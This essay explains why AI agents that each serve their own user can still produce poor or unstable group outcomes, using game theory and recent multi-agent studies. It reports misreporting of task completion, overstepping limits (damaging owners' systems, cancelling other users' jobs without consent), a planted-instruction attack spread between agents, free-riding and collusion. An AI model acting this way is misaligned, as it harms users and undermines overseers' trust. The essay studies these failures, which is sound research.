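# Local alignment and global stability among interacting AI agents

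## What do local alignment and global stability mean?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. It may answer a company's email, book a trip or trade shares. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Safety research has mostly looked at one agent working for one person, but agents now interact with each other in large numbers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a discussion site open only to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening.

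Tests of single agents don't show whether agents that each behave well can still produce a bad or unstable result together. A slogan from early 2026, "Local alignment ≠ global stability", expresses the view that they can. Local alignment is the good behaviour of a single agent. Global stability means that the whole population settles on an acceptable outcome, returns to it after a disturbance and keeps its norms. Whether the slogan is true depends a good deal on what counts as good behaviour and on which of these conditions the population fails to meet.

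### Good behaviour by whose standard?

The most common standard of local alignment is loyalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of making a system act according to the values and preferences of its principal. An agent that bargains hard for its user meets this standard, regardless of how the seller fares.

A second standard comes from the company that trains the underlying model and gives it norms, such as a list of requests to refuse. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures and controls it, from the provider that supplies the model, and note that both shape what the agent does. The owner and provider can want different things. One agent in their study ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked it about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy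 Lai, the provider's service cut the answer off with an "unknown error". The restriction presumably did what the provider wanted, but it left the researcher with a partial answer and no explanation.

The widest standard is concern for everyone an action affects. A prosocial agent gives others' welfare positive weight in its own objective. Economists often define social welfare simply as the sum of all parties' payoffs, where a payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a party. Current agents may be poorly equipped to meet this standard. Shapira and colleagues argue that their agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with and who else might get hurt. Their behavior could look like kindness but was closer to having no standard, because they tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

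On most tasks, an agent can be loyal, follow its developer's norms and serve the general welfare with the same action. These aims require different actions in a social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### Two loyal agents and one dilemma

Suppose two companies each send an agent to collect data from the same online service. Each agent can hold back, making requests at a modest rate, or flood the service. If both hold back, the service runs well and each company gets a payoff of 3. If only one floods, it gets its data first and its company gets 5, while the other company gets 0. If both flood, the service becomes very slow and each company gets 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with holding back as cooperation and flooding as defection. Agent A's payoff comes first in each cell.

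| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agent A is loyal and the two agents meet only once. Flooding brings A's company 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B floods, so A floods whatever B does. B floods for the same reason, and both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Neither agent disobeyed or misunderstood anything. Talking beforehand would not by itself help, because a promise to hold back doesn't change the payoffs, and a loyal agent would break it.

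The bad outcome, mutual flooding, is stable in a narrow sense. It is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that stopped flooding on its own would lower its principal's payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its principal's payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to flooding.

The problem comes from an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not bear. When A starts flooding against a restrained B, A gains 2 and B loses 3. When B then floods too, B gains 1 and A loses 4. Each step benefits the agent that takes it, but their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2.

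A common measure of such losses is the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The table lists gains, which must first be converted to costs. If a company's cost is its shortfall from the best payoff of 5, the total cost is 4 + 4 = 8 under mutual flooding and 2 + 2 = 4 under mutual restraint, so the price of anarchy is 2. This ratio depends on the choice of zero point, so it is most informative when costs have a natural zero, as minutes of delay do.

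The other two standards lead to different judgments of the same agents. If both developers had a norm against overloading other people's servers, both agents would hold back, but a norm of being helpful within the law would not ensure this. An agent that counted both companies' payoffs equally would hold back whatever the other did, because the combined payoff would be 6 rather than 5 if the other held back and 5 rather than 2 if it flooded. Two such agents would earn their companies 3 each. But one such agent facing a loyal rival would earn its own principal 0, and it is hard to see why a company would send it.

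Another option is to change the payoff table instead of the agents. The owner of the service could charge for each request or cap the request rate. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments, and mechanism design is the choice of such rules.

### How the whole can fail

The two flooding agents illustrate a poor equilibrium. The system comes to rest, in a place that everyone involved would pay to leave.

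A population of agents may also never settle. For example, a film star and a fan live in a town with two cafés. The fan's agent books a table wherever the star ate last night, and the star's agent books whichever café the fan did not visit last night. If both start in the first café, the star moves to the second, the fan follows a night later, the star moves back, and the fan follows again. This pattern repeats every four nights. There is an equilibrium, in which each agent picks a café by tossing a coin, but agents that react to the previous night in this way will not find it. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that equilibrium is a static concept, and that agents that adapt to one another need a dynamic one, which treats strategies as quantities that change over time. Strategies can cycle regularly, as in the café example, or they can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning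 that they change irregularly under fixed rules and tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails.

The remaining failure is norm drift, in which the group adopts behaviour that its members would reject alone. An agent that would never skip a safety check alone might skip one after watching several others do so. This can happen without any change in the agents' payoffs, and the group may look calm throughout. A related worry in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is that agents could come to depend on one another so heavily that the group develops a goal of keeping itself running, even though no member showed such a goal.

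These failures require different evidence and remedies. A fee on requests might help the two companies but would not help the star and the fan, who want opposite things. Steadying the agents' reactions would not help the companies, which are already in a steady state. A group whose norms have drifted might pass every test of steadiness and efficiency.

### Where the slogan comes from

The slogan comes from a widely shared post on X in late February 2026, which a blog reprinted under the title *how autonomous AI agents, when placed in competitive or open environments* (2026). The author, who posts as Alex Prompter, was summarising *Agents of Chaos*. In Prompter's account, the researchers simulate environments in which AI agents compete and coordinate over time, and the agents come to seek power, deceive, sabotage and, when it benefits them, collude. Prompter says this requires no malicious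 prompts because the instability "emerges from incentives", so even well-aligned agents can produce chaotic results at scale. Prompter adds that the paper does not mention OpenClaw.

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to a memory, messaging channels and tools for acting on a computer. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on it, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They did not simulate a competition, and no agent earned a reward for beating another. They gave the agents working email accounts, a place on a private chat server and nearly unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, sometimes innocently but often trying to break them, a practice known as red-teaming. Humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents could act on a schedule but rarely did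 so unless someone told them to, and they kept asking for instructions.

Readers on X attached a correction to the post, but it addressed only the paper's attribution and left the description of the experiment uncorrected. Prompter had credited the paper to Stanford and Harvard, and they explained that it was a preprint by a large group from many institutions. Of the 38 authors, one lists Stanford and two list Harvard. Northeastern University has the most authors.

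The paper has eleven main case studies and five more in which the agents mostly withstood what the researchers tried. In the main cases, agents obeyed strangers, gave away private information, did disproportionate damage to their owners' systems, used resources without limit and mistook an impostor for the owner. Several reported a task as complete when it was not. Almost all of these are failures of loyalty in a single agent, so they cannot show what happens when every agent is individually sound, which is the situation the slogan is about.

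Several of the cases do involve agents influencing one another, with both good and bad results. One agent had learned to download research papers and, when asked, taught the skill to another whose machine was set up differently. The two worked through the differences until the second agent succeeded. In another case, the same openness spread harmful instructions. An outsider had slipped them into a document that one agent relied on, and that agent passed the document to a second agent without being asked. In a third case, two agents rightly dismissed an impostor's message, but both relied on the same unsafe way of checking it. They took each other's agreement as confirmation, although two agents that agree for the same reason provide little more assurance than one. Their reliance on the same check resembles correlated behaviour, in which agents make the same choice at the same time because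 they share a model, data or reasoning.

Norms among interacting agents can drift towards safety, although people usually imagine the opposite. In one case, a researcher made the same doubtful request to two agents separately, and one refused while the other complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent activities in a shared channel. The agent that had refused warned the other, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. This is a single incident, but it is a reason not to assume that interaction always makes agents worse.

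The preprint reported that two agents, told by a researcher to keep answering each other's messages, went on for nine days or more. After checking the text against their logs, Shapira and colleagues changed this in the later web version to about an hour, after which the agents stopped by themselves. They also opened a public list of corrections, *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*. The web version makes clear that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's own security advice, under which strangers should not have direct access to an agent's channels. Some of the trouble therefore came from this set-up and may not occur in a more careful one.

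Shapira and colleagues argue that interaction between agents causes "multi-agent amplification", in which individual failures compound and new ones appear, such as an agent mistaking its own messages for those of a twin. The cases show that such failures can happen but not how often, as the paper acknowledges, because the aim was to find counterexamples rather than estimate rates. Without failure rates for agents both alone and together, we can't tell how much interaction added. The study also gives agents no payoffs to compete for, doesn't measure whether a population settles, and includes no more than six agents. It provides almost no evidence on whether incentives push well-aligned agents into disorder, which is the claim that made the post famous.

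None of this makes the slogan false. The prisoner's dilemma shows that agents loyal to their own principals can still produce a bad outcome for the principals together, and that argument is decades older than language models. Hammond and colleagues made the same point about AI a year before the post, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". They go further than the dilemma, arguing that even capable, aligned agents with nearly identical objectives may end in disaster.

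### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of agents fail by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. The resulting categories are miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they were to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each trained model followed its own convention correctly, and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. They lacked a shared rule, so concern for everyone's welfare would not have helped, but a brief exchange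 of messages in time would have. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources.

They are less hopeful about conflict, which may get worse as agents grow more capable. Conflict here means any outcome, among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain, that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and an assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Mutual flooding in the table above is conflict in this sense, because both companies would get 3 instead of 1 if they both showed restraint. The lopsided outcome of 5 and 0 is not, because the loser can't do better without the winner doing worse.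 It is still worse for social welfare than mutual restraint, since it totals 5 rather than 6.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The standard case is a market in which sellers' pricing agents keep prices high at the customers' expense. When prices or output stay at harmful levels without any explicit agreement, the collusion is tacit, and there is some evidence that pricing algorithms can learn it. The same table describes this case if holding back means keeping the price up and flooding means undercutting. The sellers' best joint result is still 3 each, but now it is paid for by customers, whose payoffs are not in the table. Mutual defection, which was the disaster in the earlier story, is now healthy competition. Whether cooperation between agents is good therefore depends on whose payoffs are counted.

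This division does not correspond neatly to the distinction between poor equilibria, unsettled populations and drifting norms. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by what people want from the agents. They treat instability separately, as "destabilising dynamics", one of seven risk factors that can lead to any of the failures. Changes in a group's collective behaviour fall mostly under two other risk factors, selection pressures and emergent agency. The same type of failure can therefore arise in different ways. For example, two drivers with a common goal can miscoordinate because each has settled on a different side of the road, or because each keeps swerving to match the other. A rule that stops the swerving may not change what the settled drivers do.

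## Can agents loyal to their own users produce a result that no user wants?

When two agents share a server, each can work out whom it is slowing down. In a large population, one agent's choice harms each of many strangers only a little, but the harms add up. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920, using two roads that connect the same two places.

### Two roads

Suppose many cars have to make the same trip, so many that no single car matters much, and each can take one of two roads. The first road is wide and slow, and always takes an hour. The second is narrow but can be much faster. Its travel time in hours is x, the share of the cars using it, so it takes fifteen minutes if a quarter of the cars are on it and an hour if all of them are. Each driver has a navigation agent that picks the quicker road.

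The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so every agent picks it and everyone spends an hour driving. This is an equilibrium, because no driver can shorten the trip by switching roads. Yet if half the cars took each road, half the drivers would spend an hour and the rest thirty minutes, for an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes. Nobody would arrive later than before, and if the drivers took turns, each would save fifteen minutes a trip on average. But a loyal agent on the wide road would then move to the narrow one, because doing so would halve its user's journey.

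The narrow road fills up because each driver who joins it bears only part of the travel time they add. When the road carries a share x of the traffic, one more car spends x on it and delays the cars already there by another x in total, adding 2x to total travel time. Total travel time is lowest when half the traffic is on each road, because 2x then equals the travel time on the wide road, which is 1. Unless a toll charges them for the delay to others, the agents ignore it and keep joining until x reaches 1.

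Dividing the average delay at equilibrium, 1, by the lowest possible average delay, 0.75, gives a price of anarchy of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network of any size has a higher ratio than Pigou's two roads if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

The bound fails when congestion sets in suddenly. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, changes the travel time on the narrow road from x to x^d, so that with a large d the road stays fast until it is nearly full. All the agents still take it and spend an hour. The best plan diverts a minority of cars and makes the trip very quick for the rest. With d = 10, the average trip under this plan takes about 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and the ratio grows without limit as d rises. Computer systems are often closer to this case than to the linear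 one, since waiting times in a standard queue rise sharply as the load nears capacity. But in the standard queueing model, doubling the capacity of every link makes selfish routing at least as good as ideal routing was at the original capacity.

In Pigou's example, the drivers who end up on the wide road gain nothing from the better split. Everyone loses in an example from Dietrich Braess, which Roughgarden and Tardos also describe. Two routes lead from start to finish. Each has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and one that takes a time equal to the share of traffic on it. Traffic divides evenly, so each trip takes 1.5 units. Then someone builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets a car use both of the stretches that slow with traffic and neither of the fixed ones. Each stretch that slows with traffic takes at most 1 unit, so an agent can't do worse by taking the shortcut,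 whatever the others do. They all take it, and each trip now takes 2 units. Every driver would prefer the shortcut closed, even though every agent has followed its user's instructions.

### One agent per user

Language-model agents can fall into a similar trap. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Polling more often presumably helped an agent against its rivals while using up capacity they all needed. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have got through if the agents had held back, so the experiment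 only illustrates the problem and can't be used to calculate a price of anarchy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares how a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, and a team in which each user has a separate agent handle the same requests. Only some of the teams had a channel for messages. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios, with 20 runs of most scenarios under each arrangement. Depending on the scenario, the users share a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, the calendar of a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking. All the scenarios except the three with the code queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

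In one scenario, four researchers share a cluster and a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model produces. Their 92 jobs, set to run overnight, need 288 million. Every job starts automatically and needs about fifteen hours. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out when the jobs are about a third done, and almost nothing finishes. The same budget could instead cover all 40 of Nadia's jobs, which a launch decision depends on, and half of Viktor's ten. That would be a good compromise, and the other two users have more or less offered it. Omar calls his own jobs routine, and Rosa tells her agent that Friday is fine for hers.

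Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of them, for teams that could exchange messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue: share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
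| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request about a group order or booking, such as getting only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams reached 7% and 2% of the best possible value on the computing budget. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models.

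Externalities may explain only part of the gap. On the computing budget, most agents in large teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Since jobs run unless someone stops them, an idle agent keeps its user's claim on the budget, while an agent that cuts its user's jobs gives up some of its user's work, mostly for the benefit of others. This is a social dilemma, but the agents may also have been idle because each left the problem to somebody else, and Paliskara and colleagues lean towards this explanation.

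The clinic and the group orders look even less like Pigou's roads, because the users' wishes were compatible and the harm came from failures of attention and follow-through. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time after the details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In the group orders, a message with the user's request had gone to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the completed team runs. But that agent had the message in front of it at checkout in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model.

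The fixes that worked differ accordingly:

- On the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to put the budget where it did the most good. Teams with a lead beat teams without one at every size. When the lead also had orders to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.
- In the code queue, teams reached 97% of the best value once every agent knew the release manager's order of priorities and a lead dropped the last item. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without a lead.
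- In the clinic, the best instructions told agents not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on facts that came from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators.
- For group orders, a lead made no difference. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%.

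The comparisons with the coordinator are a little unfair to it, because it did not get these extra instructions. On the computing budget, its instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The original gap between the coordinator and the team is also ambiguous. The coordinator had a different goal from the team's agents and also saw every request in one place, so the study doesn't show how much of its advantage came from trying to serve all the users and how much from knowing what they wanted.

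### Reasoning and free-riding

Economic games remove most of this ambiguity because their payoffs are explicit. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four and doubled the pot. Each contributed point becomes two, but only half a point returns to the player who gave it. Free-riding in this social dilemma means keeping one's own points while taking a share of what the others contribute.

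They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o paid in 96 times out of 100, and its reasoning model o1 only 20 times. With reasoning, the figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 100 to 2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 99 to 93. DeepSeek's V3 paid in only 23 times even without reasoning. Over ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740.

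GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so testing reasoning within one model is more informative. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o go through five or six steps before deciding, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". An agent following such a step may be obeying its own prompt more than working out the logic of the game.

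*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer version with seven agents and fifteen rounds, in which agents could join a group that allowed rewards and fines. The prompts explained the rules but suggested no goal. An agent counted as a free-rider if it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. The free-riding rate was 69% for the reasoning model o1-mini, 51% for o1-preview, also a reasoning model, and zero for four ordinary models. But reasoning did not always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini, another reasoning model, had rates of 7%, 0% and 30% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

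These models are now old, and the distinction between reasoning and ordinary models is less clear among newer ones. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. They had told every agent to maximise its own points, which probably matters greatly. Under that instruction, even GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in most of the games.

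Other recent tests had more varied results. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, as one would expect if people cooperate partly to earn cooperation later. Most of the models did not adjust in this way, and several kept cooperating by default. By contrast, the reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave more weight to their partner's strategy than ordinary models did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was in each player's own interest, which the ordinary models did not.

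*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested a choice closer to agents' real work. An agent could earn a small reward on its own task, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when it would gain slightly by helping, and never when it would lose slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 switched at nearly the same point, but still helped in 46.3% of all the choices where it would lose by helping. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%, although it understood the payoffs perfectly, and it sometimes gave the other agent's safety as its reason.

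Fable 5 was less generous when its partner was another live agent instead of a script. It helped 55.6% of the time with no fee and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, half the level at which helping stopped being worthwhile for the pair. So newer models still free-ride, but a model's behavior in one game poorly predicts its behavior in the next. Better reasoning seems mainly to make agents follow the payoffs more closely, which benefits the group only when the payoffs reward cooperation.

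### Are these agents simply misaligned?

One could object that a well-aligned agent wouldn't flood a queue or live off other agents' contributions, so these experiments show bad agents rather than a problem with good ones. This is true of some of the evidence. An agent that overlooks its own user's request is failing by any standard. In the group orders, agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, according to an AI judge that Paliskara and colleagues had not checked against human judgments. And in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models deliberately withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, which no social dilemma can excuse.

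If local alignment means loyalty, the objection fails for Pigou's drivers, because each navigation agent finds its user the quickest route. Loyalty can't require an agent to bring about the even split, which would save users time on average, because no single agent can do so. An agent can only move its own user to the slow road, with no assurance that the others will follow. The agents in *CoopEval* were also following instructions when they defected. Loyalty is harder to judge for the free-riders in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, because they had no user and no stated goal. They show how a model behaves by default, which is more a matter for its developer.

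Developers' norms can prevent some of these outcomes and make others worse. In the scenario with a shared computing budget, any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Most people would want a norm against such interference, but agents that follow it may let a shared budget run out. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because the interference reduced demand.

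If local alignment means concern for everyone's welfare, flooding and free-riding are misaligned and the objection succeeds, but this definition requires more than loyalty to one's own user. When Fable 5 took a private loss to protect another agent, it served the general welfare at the expense of a principal who wanted the highest payoff. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that an open system can't assume that every agent has instructions to be good to others, or that such instructions will survive pressure to perform. The mixed groups in Li and Shirado's experiment show where that pressure comes from. Groups with more o1 earned less overall, but within a group o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, so an owner who compared the two models there would choose o1.

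## Would agents that share one goal avoid the problem?

Loyal agents fall into social dilemmas because their principals want different things. A stricter standard of local alignment removes that difference by having every agent maximise the same measure of everyone's welfare. The two agents that flooded a server in the earlier example would then both hold back.

When agents share one goal, the outcome with the highest welfare is an equilibrium. Any gain for one agent is also a gain in welfare, so if an agent could gain by changing its choice alone, the new outcome would have higher welfare than the maximum, which is impossible.

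A shared goal guarantees only that the agents will stay at the best outcome once they reach it. They may settle on a worse outcome, or lack the information to identify the best one.

### Stuck in the wrong place

Suppose two agents must each pick a file format, A or B, for work they will later combine. Each cell of the payoff table needs only one number because both agents have the same payoff.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
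|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 0 | 6 |

The best outcome is for both agents to pick A, but both picking B is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to A alone would cut welfare from 6 to 0. More concern for others can't help, since these agents already care only about welfare. Each needs confidence that the other will pick A. If an agent thinks the other will pick A with probability p, its expected welfare is 10p from picking A and 6(1 − p) from picking B. A is therefore the better choice only if p is above 3/8, and an agent with good reason to think p is lower should pick B.

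Talking helps here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that promises to pick A has no reason to break the promise if it expects the other agent to keep the same promise.

A shared goal also guarantees that agents settle if they move one at a time, because every change raises welfare and the number of outcomes is finite. The guarantee no longer holds if they move at the same time, because two agents that each switch to match the other's last choice can keep mismatching.

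Agents that share one goal can get stuck in an extremely expensive equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies games in which agents split the cost of whatever they use. To put figures on its example, suppose ten agents share a data service that costs $10,000 a month, when a $100 service would do equally well. A loyal agent pays $1,000 for its share, so it leaves for the cheap service, and the others soon follow. An agent that minimises the total bill stays, because if it left alone, the group would pay for both services and the total would rise to $10,100. Ten loyal agents can also get stuck, but only with a service that costs up to ten times as much as the alternative, whereas there is no limit for ten agents that care only about the total.

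### Altruism and congestion

Something similar happens in congestion games, where agents compete for roads or servers that slow down with use. Pigou's two-road example assumes so many drivers that each has a negligible effect, but a few AI agents sharing some machines are better described by a game with a finite number of players, where each move makes a noticeable difference.

In the model that Chen and colleagues use, an agent minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost. It is selfish if α is 0 and fully altruistic if α is 1. When delays rise linearly with use and all agents are equally altruistic, the price of anarchy is

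(5 + 4α) / (2 + α).

The bound is 5/2 = 2.5 for selfish agents and 9/3 = 3 for agents that all minimise the total cost. So the worst equilibrium gets worse relative to the best possible outcome as the agents become more altruistic. Another group had proved the bound a year earlier, and Chen and colleagues found a small game that reaches it.

The game's abstract resources can be pictured as servers and network links. Each of three agents has its own server and link. An agent can run its job at home, on its own server and link, or away, on the other two agents' servers and the next agent's link. Every user of a server waits 2 minutes for each agent using it, and every user of a link waits 1 minute for each agent using it.

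If everyone works at home, each agent waits 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If everyone works away, each server has two users and each link has one, so each agent waits 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

If one agent goes home, its own wait falls from 9 minutes to 8. Another agent's wait rises to 10, and the third's stays at 9 because one of its servers has become faster and the other slower. The total is still 27. A selfish agent would make this move. The other two would then also do better to go home, and all three would end up at the best outcome. An altruistic agent has no reason to move, because the total does not improve.

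This trap persists without the tie. If each server's delay is 1.9 minutes per user instead of 2, going home alone strictly raises the total, and the bad equilibrium's total is still 2.97 times that of the good one.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain the general pattern in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. An altruist takes into account how its move affects all the other agents, so it will accept some situations that a selfish agent would leave. More situations therefore count as stable, including some bad ones.

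The larger set of stable outcomes can also include better ones, which is a partial defence of altruism. For linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible total delay. This limit falls from 2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, in line with the proof above. A designer who can choose where the agents start, or recommend an outcome to them, should care mostly about the best equilibrium, but the worst one also matters when agents from many companies reach an equilibrium without such guidance.

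Some congestion games have no such trap. If all agents have the same choices, each uses just one resource, and none randomises, the price of anarchy for linear delays falls from 4/3 to 1 as agents become more altruistic. It also falls to 1 in Pigou's example, where altruistic drivers consider the delay they add for others, so the traffic divides evenly. Each driver there changes the total only very slightly, so the population can move towards the best outcome in small steps that are each an improvement, whereas the three agents with servers would have to make one large change.

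*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building agents that give weight to others' welfare, replies that congestion games are not social dilemmas. In a congestion game, no action is cooperative in itself, because the best road depends on where everyone else is driving. In a dilemma as the paper defines it, cooperating raises total welfare whatever the others do. The reply is right about dilemmas of that kind, where agents that care only about total welfare can't get stuck in mutual defection. But a shared goal usually can't guarantee as much for agents that divide up work or choose a common standard, because the right action for each depends on what the others do, as in a congestion game.

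### When only some agents share the goal

A company could give its own agents the shared goal, but not everyone else's. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied this case for drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, some fully altruistic and the rest selfish. When delays grow linearly with traffic and half the traffic is altruistic, total travel time can be 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish. That is a larger increase than selfishness itself can cause, since total travel time when everyone is selfish is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible (a ratio called the price of anarchy).

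Brown's worst case has only three roads. One always takes two hours, one takes 2x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and one always takes one hour. The half of the drivers who will be altruists can't use the one-hour road.

- If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take the 2x road and the rest can take the one-hour road. Everyone travels for an hour, which is also the best possible result.
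- If the restricted drivers are altruists, they may take the two-hour road to keep the 2x road clear. The selfish drivers then fill the 2x road and leave the one-hour road empty. The selfish drivers still travel for an hour, the altruists travel for two, and the average is 1.5 hours.

The altruists' sacrifice benefits nobody. They make room for drivers who had an equally good road of their own.

The harm is greatest when the population is evenly split, and it disappears as the share of altruists approaches 0% or 100%. It also depends on the altruists having fewer roads to choose from. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that adding altruists never increases total travel time if every driver can use every route and the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side, with no shortcut like Braess's. AI agents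 often don't meet the equal-access condition, because their owners give them different tools and permissions.

In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik found that when a finite number of partly altruistic agents weigh their own delay against the total delay, there is often no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one choice. One exception is when delays grow linearly with the number of agents using a resource.

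### Scattered facts

So far the agents have known how welfare depends on their choices, but in practice each usually knows only part of the situation. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of this problem, starting with *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955). They define a team as a group of decision-makers with the same interests and beliefs but different information.

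A small example shows how agents can do worse when information is scattered among them. Two agents run depots that share one loading bay. Each depot has an urgent parcel with probability ½, independently of the other, and each agent can see only its own depot. Delivering a parcel is worth 10, but if both agents send a van, the vans block each other and nothing gets delivered.

An agent that could see both depots would deliver a parcel whenever either had one, which is three times in four, and would earn 7.5 on average. Without messages, each agent could send a van whenever it has a parcel. This works only when exactly one depot has a parcel, which is half the time, so it earns 5 on average. The agents could also agree that only the first depot sends a van, which earns 5 as well. No other rule does better. The agents share the same goal and follow the best available rule, yet they lose a third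 of the possible value. A single message from one depot to the other, reporting whether it has a parcel, would recover the entire loss.

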